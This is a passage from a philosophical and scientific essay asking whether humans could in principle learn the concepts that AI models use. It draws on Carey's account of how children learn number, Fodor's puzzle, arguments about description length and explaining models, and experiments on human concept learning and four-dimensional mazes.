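According to Carey's *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), babies have two ways of keeping track of quantity. They can hold up to three things in mind, with one mental symbol for each, so a baby represents three crackers as "cracker, cracker, cracker" and has no symbol for three. They also have a rough sense of amount, which lets them tell a large set from a much larger one but not ten from eleven. Toddlers pick up a little more from grammar, such as the difference between "a" and "some". None of this is enough to represent exactly seven.

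Soon after they turn two, middle-class American children can recite the first few counting words while pointing to things one at a time, but the words mean no more to them than "a, b, c, d" would. *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* describes a girl of two and a half who correctly counts the three crackers on her plate. When her father asks for two, she hands him all three.

Children learn the first few number words separately. *The Development of Subitizing in Bilingual Children* describes the usual test, in which an experimenter asks the child for a certain number of objects. A "one-knower" hands over one object when asked for one, but can't reliably produce any other number. Seven to nine months later, she learns "two", then "three" and sometimes "four". Carey thinks the child remembers a sample set for each word, such as a pair for "two", and uses the word for any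 set that matches the sample one to one. She can't learn many more number words this way, because she can't hold larger sets in mind.

At about three and a half, she counts three things, ends on "three", and notices that she already uses this word for a set of that size. This leads her to compare the list of words with the sets, and she sees that each time she moves one word along the list, the set grows by one thing. She infers that the same is true for the rest of the words she can recite, so "seven" must mean one more than "six", although she has never held seven things in mind at once. Now she can count out seven crackers. She can also say how many there will be if someone adds another, which children at earlier stages can't do for numbers whose words they haven't learned.

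Carey calls this process Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The child first learns the counting words and their order as placeholders, and learns what they mean later. Carey (2004), in *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, concedes that nobody can pull herself up by her own bootstraps, but keeps the name because she wants to explain a kind of learning that many people have called impossible.

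The child takes about another six months to connect the words with her rough sense of amount. Later she realises that there is no highest number, and she may be in high school before she sees whole numbers as belonging among the fractions. Some people never begin this process. Studies of the Pirahã, an Amazonian people with no counting words, found no sign that they represent larger numbers exactly. So the concept doesn't seem to develop by itself as children grow, and an easily taught list of words can make it possible to learn.

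### Fodor's puzzle

Jerry Fodor thought that nobody could learn a really new concept. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025), by Rule and Piantadosi, sets out his reasoning. In a typical learning experiment, people look at shapes, some of which the experimenter calls "daxes", and try to work out what a dax is. Someone might guess that a dax is anything small or red, and check the guess against more examples. To make this guess she must already have the concepts of small, red and "or", so she learns only that this combination is the right one. If the concept isn't a combination of ones she already has, she can't test a guess about it, because to make the guess she would need the concept she is trying to learn.

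Fodor could find hardly any everyday concepts that break down into simpler ones. He concluded that nearly all everyday concepts are innate, including the concept of a carburettor, though he admitted in 1981 that he wasn't convinced.

If he was right, people are born with a fixed stock of basic concepts and can only combine them. We couldn't learn any concept that can't be built from that stock. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to a programming language. Nothing you write in Python lets Python express something it couldn't express before.

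Carey replies that not all learning consists of testing guesses. Indigo buntings are songbirds that migrate by the stars. As nestlings, they watch the night sky rotate and store the pattern of stars around the centre of rotation as north. When researchers raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky rotated around a different point, the birds later steered by that point, which they hadn't chosen from a list of candidates. Rule and Piantadosi aren't persuaded by the example, since the birds may only be filling in a detail of something innate and may not have a *concept* of north.

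The counting example supports Carey's argument better. A child can say "seven" in the right place in the counting list long before she has the concept. She can therefore keep using the word while she learns the concept, and never has to guess that "seven" means seven.

The philosopher Georges Rey objected that the child must have possessed the concept all along and only made it available for use. Carey answers that in this sense we are all born possessing every concept we will ever learn, which nobody would deny and which explains nothing. She is right that this sense of "possess" doesn't help us determine what people can learn. A girl who can't count out seven crackers at age three but can at age four has acquired something in between.

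But Carey concedes that if babies turn out to have enough logic to define the whole numbers, she will withdraw her claim that learning to count lets children express something they couldn't have expressed before. *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, a 2012 paper by Piantadosi and colleagues, describes a computer model that learns number words purely by combining what it starts with. It starts with the concepts of sets of one, two, three and four things, the memorised list of words, and some powerful logic. After going through more than 11,000 combinations, it arrives at a rule that works for every word up to "ten": if the set has one thing in it, say "one"; otherwise, take a thing away, find the word for what is left, and say the next word on the list. The model goes through the one-knower and two-knower stages in the same order as children.

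Carey points out that the model's designers gave it the logic, and that nobody has shown that toddlers have it. Being able to define a concept also doesn't show that we learned it from the definition. Carey (2011, *Precis of the origin of concepts*) notes that a chemist may define gold as the element with atomic number 79, but no child starts out with the concept of an atomic number. Other psychologists also doubt her account. Spelke (2011, *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*) thinks that language helps children form number concepts in some other way, and Dehaene, Sablé-Meyer and Ciccione (2025, *Origins of numbers*) think that people build exact numbers from more basic ideas such as repetition. So we don't yet know whether children could have put the concept of number together from earlier ones.

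People can outgrow the concepts they start with if Carey is right, though one example doesn't show how far. If her opponents are right, the universality thesis depends on whether those starting concepts are rich enough. Rule and Piantadosi think they probably are. They argue that humans are unlikely to have any expressive power left to gain in theory, although limits on memory and time keep most combinations of concepts out of reach in practice. Their argument is about what people could compute, so it doesn't address McGinn's claim that a man born blind can't grasp what it is like to see red. It is more relevant to machine concepts, which are all computed. If the argument is right, some combination of human concepts would pick out the same cases as any given machine concept, but it might be too long for anyone to find, or to understand once found.

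### Davidson and Nagel

Donald Davidson argued, in his 1974 paper *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, that we can't make sense of minds whose concepts are wholly beyond us. He assumed that creatures with such concepts would speak a language that we couldn't translate at all. But to recognise noises as speech, we have to work out that some of them express the speaker's beliefs, and by then we have begun to translate. Any evidence that we couldn't translate a single sentence would equally be evidence that the noises weren't a language.

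Davidson thought that we don't understand truth apart from translation. We know what it takes for the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" to be true because we know that it is true if snow is white. If we could say nothing of this sort about any alien sentence, he thought, we wouldn't know what we meant if we objected that the aliens' theories could still be true.

Davidson's argument is about a complete failure of translation. If an alien could talk with us about stones, food and arithmetic but had one concept that no human could learn, we would still have plenty of evidence that it was speaking. Davidson also discussed partial failures, but there he argued only that we can't sharply separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs, which doesn't show that we could learn the alien's extra concept.

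Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people whose minds never develop past the level of a nine-year-old's. We can translate their language, but they can't learn general relativity. If they were the only people who existed, spacetime would still be curved, and they still couldn't understand how. If one of them suspected that there were truths none of them could understand, and another used Davidson's argument to tell him that the idea made no sense, the one using Davidson's argument would be wrong. Likewise, there might be beings who understand things that we can't, just as we understand things that these people can't, and even if no such beings exist, there might still be truths that we can't understand.

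Nagel shows that our inability to make sense of closed concepts doesn't rule them out, but he doesn't show that we are like the nine-year-olds. His example also helps meet Dennett's demand for a creature that can understand a question but not its answer. Some people with intellectual disabilities can ask how a telephone works but never follow the explanation. Deutsch would attribute this to damaged hardware, and he may be right. Still, these people can talk, ask questions and give reasons. If that isn't enough to make someone a universal explainer, Deutsch needs to say what else it takes and how we know that the rest of us have it.

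### How much time is enough?

Every version of the thesis includes the words "enough time". People usually learn a concept far faster than anyone discovered it. Mathematicians took centuries to develop calculus, and students now learn it in a year or so because their teachers leave out most of the wrong turns. So the thesis can allow for a concept that takes two hundred years to discover, but it would have trouble with one whose shortest possible course of training took that long. Students don't inherit their teachers' understanding, so each generation would have to start from the beginning, and every student would die with most of the course unfinished. The concept would be learnable only in the weak sense that people would learn it if they lived for three lifetimes, and nobody would ever actually learn it.

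Extra time might not even help. Suppose a student learns ten new parts of a theory every day, and each day forgets one per cent of the parts she knows. Her knowledge stops growing when the two balance, at $N$ parts:

$$10 = 0.01\,N, \qquad N = 1000$$

If understanding a theory requires holding five thousand parts in mind at once, a person won't grasp it however long she studies. She needs a shorter version of the theory or a better memory.

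Deutsch would give the learner a faster brain with more storage, which may perhaps be possible one day. Until then, the thesis that people can learn any concept is much more useful with a deadline. For example, one could claim that a healthy adult can grasp any concept within forty years of full-time study, using tools that help her understand it rather than just do the work for her. Without a deadline, one can always say that a student who failed for forty years might have succeeded in the forty-first. The same applies to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the general methods that neural networks learn. An engineer who has to decide this month whether to trust a model needs to know whether she can understand it by then.

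## What counting and computation arguments prove

Pierucci and colleagues offer a counting argument. There are more properties that a network's internal states could have than descriptions that anyone could write. Unlike arguments about monkeys, children and brains, this argument does not depend on disputed facts about minds.

### More properties than descriptions

A network's state is the list of numbers that makes up its activity at one step. Pierucci and colleagues treat a property as the set of possible states that have it. For example, "the model is representing Paris" corresponds to the set of states in which this is true. A set chosen by tossing a coin for each state would also count as a property.

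A description is a finite string of symbols, such as a sentence, a formula or a program. You could put every possible description in one endless numbered list, shortest first, so mathematicians call the collection countable. If a network has infinitely many possible states, its properties aren't countable, by a theorem of Georg Cantor's. To see why, you can number some of the states 1, 2, 3 and so on, and build a set that includes state 1 exactly when description 1 doesn't apply to it, state 2 exactly when description 2 doesn't apply to it, and so on. This set differs from description 1 on state 1, from description 2 on state 2, and so on, so no description on the list picks it out.

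The last paragraph described the missing set, but only by referring to what every description on the list means, which no description on the list can do without contradiction. A richer language could do this, but it would have missing sets of its own. So the argument shows that every language has some properties it can't describe, but it doesn't show that any single property can't be described in any language. For any particular set, there could be a language with a symbol for it, though having the symbol wouldn't make anyone understand the set.

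Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states. Every property can therefore be described by listing the states that have it. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and say that the gap becomes one of description length. A network with $N$ states has $2^N$ properties, and most of them have no compact description.

Take a network with just ten units, each of which is either on or off. It has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states and therefore $2^{1024}$ properties. To describe any one of them, go through the states in a fixed order and write 1 for each state that has the property and 0 for each that doesn't. This takes 1,024 binary digits, or bits. Now count the strings that are shorter than 1,000 bits:

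$$2^0 + 2^1 + \dots + 2^{999} = 2^{1000} - 1$$

Even if every one of these strings described a different property, they would cover only a tiny share of the total:

$$\frac{2^{1000}-1}{2^{1024}} < \frac{1}{2^{24}} = \frac{1}{16{,}777{,}216}$$

Fewer than one property in 16 million has a description at least 25 bits shorter than the full list. A better language wouldn't change this, because this limit holds for every way of matching strings to properties.

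The full list would fill about a third of a page with ten units, but with 300 units it would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Why the gap isn't between humans and machines

A computer has exactly as many 999-bit strings available as a person does, so the counting argument can't show that a machine could have a concept that people can't. If this limit is closure at all, it is closer to McGinn's absolute closure, in which no possible mind can grasp the concept, than to the relative kind that matters for machines.

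Nearly all the properties without short descriptions also resemble the coin-toss set. Knowing which of the first thousand states belong to such a set doesn't help you predict whether the next one does. Such a set wouldn't help a network trained to recognise cars, since training favours distinctions that help with new pictures, and those have to follow some regularity. Pierucci and colleagues also regard most such sets as arbitrary. They say researchers have to examine trained models to find out whether they use distinctions outside human concepts, and they don't want to declare unfamiliar representations permanently unknowable.

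Everything a trained model computes has a finite description, namely its weights (the numbers that training has set) and the rules for doing arithmetic with them. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) leaves uncountable collections aside because an AI system runs on a computer. It can therefore compute only what some program computes, and a program is a finite string. Since a machine concept is part of what the model computes, one could describe it completely by giving the weights and a way of reading it off the model's activity. The indescribable properties of the infinite version therefore can't be machine concepts.

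The description of a machine concept can be very long. A model with a billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes 16 billion bits to write down. Printed at four bits per character and 3,000 characters per page, it would fill about 1.3 million pages. So the counting argument doesn't show whether a machine concept has a description short and clear enough for a person to use.

### Doing the arithmetic by hand

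Someone might answer that a person could just work through the 1.3 million pages. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To produce a token, a typical model with a billion weights multiplies each weight by some number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations for each weight, or about two billion altogether. A clerk who did one operation a second, day and night, would need

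$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000{,}000}{60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365} \approx 63 \text{ years}.$$

At the end of her life's work she might have the word "the".

A thousand clerks sharing the work perfectly could finish in a little over three weeks, and a computer does it in a fraction of a second. But the thousand clerks would understand no more than the one did. Their sheets would contain the numbers for every feature the model used, perhaps including one that tracked whether the sentence was about a ship, and nobody would have noticed it. To find out what the model would have written if the sentence had been about a train, they would have to redo the calculation.

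Deutsch says a brain can carry out any computation, but being able to carry out a model's computation doesn't mean a person understands it. To understand it, people need a description they can think with, which would have to be far shorter than the model's weights.

### How short can an accurate explanation be?

A network's weights are often a longer description of what it does than necessary. Suppose a network with a million weights has learned to tell even numbers from odd ones and never makes a mistake. You can describe everything it does by saying that it checks whether the last digit is even. Suzuki and Wang give the example of the string "01" repeated a million times, which a single line of code can print. The length of the shortest program that produces something is its Kolmogorov complexity, the usual mathematical measure of how far a description can be compressed.

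Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that any explanation simpler than a model's own shortest description must be wrong about at least one input. If a shorter program agreed with the model on every input, it would itself be a description of the model, so the original description wouldn't have been the shortest. The theorem doesn't establish how many inputs the simpler explanation gets wrong. It might be one in a trillion, and a user might never encounter it. Rao also argues that an explanation of what a model does within a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than a full explanation.

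Suzuki and Wang connect the length of an explanation with how well the model performs. Suppose you have a completely faithful explanation of a model that answers questions. By this they mean one from which a computer could calculate, as precisely as you like, the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. You can then use the explanation to write down the correct answer to a question in a roundabout way. First give the explanation, and then add a few bits to indicate which of the answers the model thinks likely is the correct one. If the model gave the correct answer a probability of $q$, you need about $-\log_2 q$ extra bits, which is one bit for a probability of a half and ten bits for about one in a thousand. Together, the explanation and the extra bits describe the correct answer, so they can't be shorter than its shortest description. If the explanation is $\ell$ bits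 long, then on average, leaving out some small terms and a constant,

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q] + \ell \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[C(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})],$$

where $C$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the question. A good model makes the first term small. So if the right-hand side is much larger than that term, the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang assume that nobody can understand a very long explanation, since people can read and remember only so much. They conclude that when a model performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both understandable and completely faithful. They recommend explaining only the parts of its behaviour that matter for a given use, which their theorem doesn't rule out.

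The inequality is weaker than it looks, because you can describe an answer by writing it out, so its complexity can't be much greater than its length. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than a typical answer. It becomes stronger if you apply it to many questions at once. Each capital city has a short name, but no rule gets you from "Burkina Faso" to "Ouagadougou", so any program that gives the capital of every country must contain the whole list in some form. A faithful explanation of a model that can produce the capitals must contain the list too, along with the irregular French verbs, the boiling points of solvents and everything else the model has learned.

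An explanation of this kind would be very long, but every part of it could be easy to understand. A telephone directory, for example, is too long to memorise, but its entries are simple. We can therefore infer little about any single machine concept from the length of a complete explanation. A single distinction would threaten the universality thesis only if it were very long on its own, like the imaginary distinction among proteins that has a billion separate conditions.

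Neither theorem shows that any model uses such a distinction, and it would be hard to find out whether one does. No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, and Suzuki and Wang see little hope of calculating their measure for a realistic environment. They suspect that no short program could write as well as a large language model does, because nobody managed to generate good text before large models existed. That is reasonable evidence, but there may be a short program that nobody has found.

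A short description doesn't guarantee that people can grasp a concept either. Suppose a rule sorts ten-digit numbers by squaring the number, keeping the middle ten digits, repeating this a thousand times, and checking whether the result is even. Anyone can follow this rule, but as far as anyone knows, the only way to sort a new number is to go through all the steps. So people can't grasp the distinction in the sense that matters here, although one sentence describes it. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their measure ignores how long a program takes to run. A computer would have to go through the steps too, so this isn't an example of a concept that a machine grasps and people can't.

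Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't account for what the reader already knows. "Pictures with a cat in them" is a short description for someone who has the concept of a cat, but a program that starts from nothing would have to spell out what cats look like. Rao repeats a standard theorem that changing the programming language changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. Mathematicians can usually ignore this amount, but it matters for teaching because a translator from a bare programming language into the concepts of an educated adult would have to include most of what the adult knows.

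### Concepts that no rule leads to

*A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* defines a learner's mind as having some starting concepts, which it doesn't need to learn, and rules that each add a concept once the mind has certain others.

Suppose there are five concepts:

- $n$: number
- $w$: wave
- $l$: wavelength
- $r$: red light, as physicists define it by its wavelength
- $s$: what red looks like

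A woman blind from birth starts with $n$ and $w$, and her mind has two rules:

$$\{n, w\} \Rightarrow l, \qquad \{l\} \Rightarrow r$$

Applying every available rule at each step, she can get this far:

$$\{n, w\} \;\to\; \{n, w, l\} \;\to\; \{n, w, l, r\} \;\to\; \{n, w, l, r\}$$

The last step adds nothing, and she never reaches $s$. If she had one more rule, $\{r\} \Rightarrow s$, she would go one step further and have all five concepts. She would then be like someone who could work out what red looks like from knowing the physics. With the original rules but $s$ as an added starting concept, she would have all five after two steps.

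In the model, changing a learner's rules or starting concepts produces a different mind, because no teacher can alter either. Techniques such as the chain rule in calculus count as concepts, even though people call them rules, because teachers do teach them. When a toddler who couldn't have learned abstract algebra grows up and learns it, she counts as a new mind with more rules or more starting concepts. McGinn's claim is about humans in general, so stating it in the model's terms would require including every mind that a person could grow into.

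In mathematics, the "closure" of a mind's starting concepts is everything the mind can reach from them. This is almost the reverse of McGinn's usage, in which a concept is closed to the blind woman if it lies *outside* the closure of her starting concepts.

Let $U_m$ be everything that a mind $m$ can reach from its starting concepts, and let $U_h$ be everything that humans can reach, including the minds they grow into. The universality thesis then becomes

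$$U_m \subseteq U_h \quad \text{for every mind } m,$$

and McGinn's view is that this is false. The model can't tell us who is right. It includes a proof that no course of lessons can take a mind outside what it can reach, but this follows almost immediately from the definitions, and nobody has a list of the rules of the human mind. Dennett, who doubts that a blind man is unable to conceive of red, could simply add the rule that the woman lacks. Someone who accepts Carey's account of counting could add a rule that leads from the counting list and small sets to the concept of seven. That would record the fact that children take this step without explaining how they do it.

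### How long teaching takes

When a concept is within a learner's reach, *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* gives limits on how fast anyone can teach it to her. Each lesson adds at most one concept. If she lacks the prerequisites for a lesson, she gains no concept from it, however often the teacher rephrases it. Let $L$ be the smallest number of concepts she must add to reach the target, counting the target itself. In the example above, $L$ is 2 for red light.

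The learner may also not know which concept the teacher is aiming at. If her uncertainty about this is $H$ bits, and a lesson can give her at most $C_{\max}$ bits, then the number of lessons $T$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \;\geq\; \max\left\{\mathbb{E}[L],\; \frac{H}{C_{\max}}\right\}.$$

The prerequisites usually matter more. If the teacher has a lesson for every concept along the way, $L + 1$ lessons are always enough, because the learner can identify the target from one lesson about it.

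If the learner knows the target from the start, she has zero chance of reaching it with fewer than $L$ lessons, but with $L$ or more her chance is one if she follows the best course. Sharing lessons equally can therefore be a mistake. Suppose ten identical pupils each need six lessons to learn something, and their school can provide only thirty in total. If every pupil gets three, nobody learns it, but if five pupils get six each, those five do.

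Teaching different kinds of learner together can also be very slow. For any number $k$, one can construct $k$ learners that each need only $L$ lessons when taught alone, but need $k(L-1)+1$ lessons when they all take the same course. Four such learners who each need six lessons alone would need a shared course of 21. This is a worst case, in which each learner has to take a completely different route to the target and learns nothing from the lessons meant for the others.

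The model leaves out that real students half-understand things, forget them, and copy down formulas that make sense a month later. Its author notes that lessons might take less time if learners could store what they don't yet understand. The formulas are therefore unsuitable for predicting how long a real course will take. Still, the sudden jump from failure to success makes it hard to test whether people can learn a concept, because someone one lesson short of the target understands it no better than someone who could never reach it. A teacher might tell them apart by checking whether they are still learning the prerequisites, but she may not know what the prerequisites are for a concept that only a machine has.

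## Experiments on the limits of human concept learning

Nobody can list what a person must know before learning a machine's concept, so psychologists have mostly studied concepts they made up themselves. They build these concepts from features anyone can see and measure how hard they are to learn. Other experimenters have trained people for weeks or months on tasks that seemed to require holding more in mind than people can.

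### Why some categories are harder than others

In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins asked people to learn categories of simple objects. In the example in Middlesex University's *Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins*, each object is big or small, black or white, and a triangle or a square. Each category contains four of the eight possible objects. There are seventy ways to choose those four, but many differ only in which feature has which role, and grouping those together leaves six types.

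In the easiest type, one feature decides everything. The category might contain the four black objects, for example, so you can ignore size and shape. Here is a category of the hardest type:

- the small white triangle
- the big white square
- the big black triangle
- the small black square

You have to check all three features of every object, because changing any one of them moves the object into or out of the category. Learning that an object is black doesn't help, because only two of the four black objects belong. Learning that it is a black square doesn't help either, because only the small black square belongs.

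Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, noticed that the order of difficulty in the 1961 study matched the length of the shortest logical rule for each type. He measured length by counting how many times a rule mentions a feature. The easiest type, such as "black", has length 1. The second easiest, such as "black and square, or white and triangular", has length 4. The next three types were about equally hard, and each has length 6. The shortest rule for the hardest type is "black, and either triangular and big or square and small; or white, and either triangular and small or square and big". Its length is 10, only slightly shorter than listing all four objects with their three features each, which has length 12.

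Feldman then tested 215 people on 41 types of category defined by three or four features. He showed them drawings of "amoebas" whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. For each category, participants saw all the examples and non-examples on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then had to classify every amoeba from memory. They made more mistakes when the rule was longer, and fewer when the smaller group was labelled as the examples. These two effects explained about half of the variation in accuracy, and Feldman thought unknown strategies must account for much of the rest.

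He concluded that a concept is hard for people because it is mathematically complex, not because of a peculiarity of human minds. This would support the universality thesis, since a concept with no short rule has no short rule for a machine either. But every category in his study combined features that the participants could already see and name, so he could never have found a closed concept. His participants also had at most 20 seconds, while anyone could learn the hardest of Shepard's categories in a few minutes with pencil and paper.

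Logical length doesn't fully determine how hard a concept is to learn, even for simple objects. Later experiments used the same logical rules with features that people find hard to attend to separately, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour. People then found the second type harder than the three types that had followed it in order of difficulty.

The length of a rule also depends on the words available. Feldman's rules use only "and", "or" and "not". In the hardest category, every member has either none or two of the features *black*, *square* and *big*. Someone who notices this can replace the ten-part rule with "an even number of these features". She can then sort objects with a hundred features by going through the features one at a time, remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even. She will also know, without checking, that changing any one feature always changes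 whether an object belongs to the category.

### How many variables at once

Some distinctions seem to require a person to consider several things together. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tried to find out how many things people can consider at once. They recruited 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in interpreting the kind of data in the test. Each problem showed a bar graph of made-up data on an everyday topic, and participants had to choose the words that correctly described the data.

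The problems were about interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose people rate fresh carrot cake 9 and frozen carrot cake 4, but fresh chocolate cake 8 and frozen chocolate cake 6. Freshness matters more for carrot cake, and the size of this two-way interaction is

$$(9 - 4) - (8 - 6) = 3.$$

If the figure is 3 for iced cakes but 1 for plain ones, the effect of flavour on the importance of freshness depends on icing, which is a three-way interaction. Each further variable adds another dependency to the description and doubles the number of bars.

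Participants were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Extra reading didn't explain the drop from three-way to four-way, because the experimenters had compared single complicated problems with pairs of simpler ones that had as many bars and about as much text. They concluded that four interacting variables are about the most a person can process at once. The University of Queensland (2005), where several of the researchers worked, reported that participants' confidence fell along with their accuracy. It warned that an overloaded worker might simplify a task and so make the wrong decision.

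Yet any of the 30 participants could have calculated a five-way interaction with a pencil, starting from the graph's 32 bars and doing 31 subtractions of the kind shown above. This would give the right number without necessarily making the pattern clearer, so a participant might still be like the clerk who does a network's arithmetic. But the limit of four concerns what people can consider *at once*. It doesn't rule out a better way of seeing the pattern, such as the trick with even numbers, that would leave fewer things to consider.

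### Getting round a limit by recoding

Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. The usual explanation is that short-term memory can hold only a few items. Cowan, in *The Magical Mystery Four*, puts the central limit for young adults at three to five "meaningful items". But what counts as one item depends on what a person already knows. An American adult can remember the letters F, B and I as one item, while a child who doesn't know the abbreviation has to remember three.

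*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student, Steve Faloon, who increased his memory span from 7 digits to 79 with more than 230 hours of laboratory practice. Ericsson recalled in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that Faloon, who later became an author of the paper, was about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped to find.

Faloon was a keen runner, and he turned groups of digits into running times. The digits 3, 5, 2 and 6, for example, could become three minutes and 52.6 seconds, a good time for the mile, which made four items into one. A person with room for four items could then hold sixteen digits. If she also learned to treat four running times as a single larger group, she could hold

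$$4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$$

digits, still with only four items at the top level. This sum leaves out a good deal. In later tests, even expert runners who coded a four-digit number as a time could reliably recall only its first two digits, so memory experts also had to notice other patterns among the digits.

Chase and Ericsson proposed that skilled people store the groups in long-term memory as they hear them, and attach cues that let them fetch each group quickly. Long-term memory then holds what short-term memory otherwise would, so short-term memory needn't grow. They thought other experts do the same within their own fields. Chase and Ericsson note that expert telegraphers can lag 15 to 20 words behind the Morse code they are receiving. People who are very good at mental arithmetic generally have a digit span two or three times the normal one, as a by-product of other practice.

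Faloon's short-term memory doesn't seem to have grown. When the experimenters gave him letters instead of digits, his span fell back to about six, because he couldn't match letters to familiar times. So the 230 hours of practice had given him a skill with digits, and he would have needed to develop different codes for letters.

The method did not depend on anything peculiar to Faloon's brain. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two people, aged 19 and 23, who began with average digit spans. Their trainers taught them a system based on Chase and Ericsson's theory, and they learned to repeat strings of 80 to 90 digits.

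The 1980 paper's abstract claims that, with a suitable system, there is "seemingly no limit to memory performance with practice". That claim is about memory, and repeating 79 digits doesn't require any new concept. You can also cut a string anywhere, because each digit stays the same whatever the others are. In a five-way interaction, the effect of any one variable depends on the rest, so a learner can't simply split the variables into two groups and deal with each separately. She needs a regularity like the one about even numbers. People might learn to recode a machine's distinction, and so get round the limit of four, if it has a regularity of this sort, but not if it is more like a set chosen by tossing coins.

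### Finding the way in four dimensions

People have only ever moved around in three dimensions of space, and the brain may have a built-in model of space that can't represent anything else. Aflalo and Graziano tested this in *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (2008) by having five adults explore computer-generated mazes with a fourth dimension.

Each maze was a corridor with four straight segments joined by three right-angled bends. One bend went left or right, one went up or down, and one went "hot" or "cold", the experimenters' names for the two directions along the fourth dimension. Red and blue tints helped people see where things lay along that dimension. When the corridor turned hot, a beginner saw a dead end. She had to press a key to rotate her view until the hot direction lay straight ahead, and then walk on. At the end of the corridor she had to point back to the start,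 which she could no longer see, and the program displayed her error in degrees. Random pointing gives an average error of 90 degrees.

People could do much better than chance by using three dimensions and ignoring the fourth. Suppose all four segments have the same length. The true direction back takes in all four equally, while a player who forgets the first segment points along the other three. The angle $\theta$ between the two directions is given by

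$$\cos\theta = \frac{3}{\sqrt{3}\times\sqrt{4}} = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}, \qquad \theta = 30^\circ.$$

The segments varied in length, and a simulated player who handled three of them perfectly had an average error of 28 degrees. Aflalo and Graziano therefore counted only errors clearly below 28 degrees as evidence of four-dimensional ability.

| Participant | Four-dimensional runs | Minutes spent on them | Average error, first 10 runs | Average error, last 10 runs |
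|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 323 | 97° | 16° |
| 2 | 82 | 189 | 79° | 16° |
| 3 | 52 | 98 | 64° | 8° |
| 4 | 62 | 242 | 62° | 17° |
| 5 | 164 | 215 | 73° | 28° |

Four of the five participants passed. They couldn't have done so by memorising mazes, because the program picked each one at random from a library of a hundred, or by ignoring the fourth dimension. But *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020) reports an objection by the psychologist Ranxiao Wang, who thought that people could solve the task by algebra. A participant could remember the lengths of the four segments and work out which way each one pointed after every turn. Aflalo and Graziano had already argued that every rotation mixes the dimensions, so nobody could treat the fourth as an extra number to add at the end. That makes the algebra harder, but not impossible. The participants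 also practised at home on their own computers, where they could take as long as they liked.

Ambinder and colleagues (2009) asked four adults to make simpler judgements about four-dimensional figures. The participants viewed the figures in virtual reality, one three-dimensional slice at a time, as though walking along the fourth dimension. They judged the distance between two corners or the angle of part of the figure, without being told whether they were right. The correct answers explained between 29 and 81 per cent of the variation in their answers, depending on the person and the task. The experimenters thought that participants used visual imagery, not algebra, though the images were primitive and soon faded.

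But length is one-dimensional even in four-dimensional space. A participant might judge the three-dimensional distance by eye, notice separately how far she had moved along the fourth dimension, and increase her estimate to account for it. Wang therefore asked three adults to judge hypervolume, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume. Their estimates also correlated with the correct values, but other researchers disputed whether even this task required a four-dimensional representation.

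Another team gave people up to three hours to explore a hypercube, the four-dimensional version of a cube, before testing them. A hypercube has eight sides, each of them a cube, and the team gave each side its own colour. Twelve people began the experiment, and eight passed a navigation test by scoring at least 70 per cent. In a second test, seven of twelve scored at least 70 per cent on questions such as which colour lay opposite green. Each side touches every other side except the one opposite, so a person could answer these questions without picturing a hypercube, by listing the colours that touch green and seeing which is missing.

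People can learn to give right answers about four-dimensional space, but it is hard to tell how they do it. Ogmen and colleagues compare this to experiments in which people wore glasses that turned everything upside down. With practice, the wearers could ride a bicycle through city streets, but in general the world never came to look the right way up. Four-dimensional experience, where people have it at all, also seems fragile. *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* describes experiments in which people viewed hypercubes with displaced corners. In pilot runs, moving the corners too far made people see several linked three-dimensional objects instead of one four-dimensional object.

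These experiments tested whether people can get an intuitive feel for four-dimensional space, so they bear on psychological closure. They could not have shown that four-dimensional space is a closed concept, because mathematicians already had the concept. Mathematicians can prove theorems about hypercubes and apply them to new cases, whether or not they can picture one. Most of the participants improved within a few hours at something that human brains had no obvious reason to be able to do. This makes the kind of world our minds evolved in a less reliable guide to what people will never find intuitive.

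### What a failure can show

The fifth participant in the maze experiment stopped after about 160 runs without doing better than someone who ignored the fourth dimension. Aflalo and Graziano say their data can't show whether this person was slow or unable to learn. The first participant had also been stuck, with an average error of 46 degrees from run 20 to run 140, but improved sharply between about runs 150 and 160. If the experiment had ended at run 140, both participants would have been recorded as failures, even though the first was able to learn.

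More participants help only if the training is any good. Suppose you think it equally likely that a concept is closed and that it is learnable. If it is learnable, each person has a chance $p$ of learning it from your course. You teach $n$ people separately, and all of them fail. If their chances are independent, the probability that the concept is closed is now

$$\frac{1}{1 + (1-p)^n}.$$

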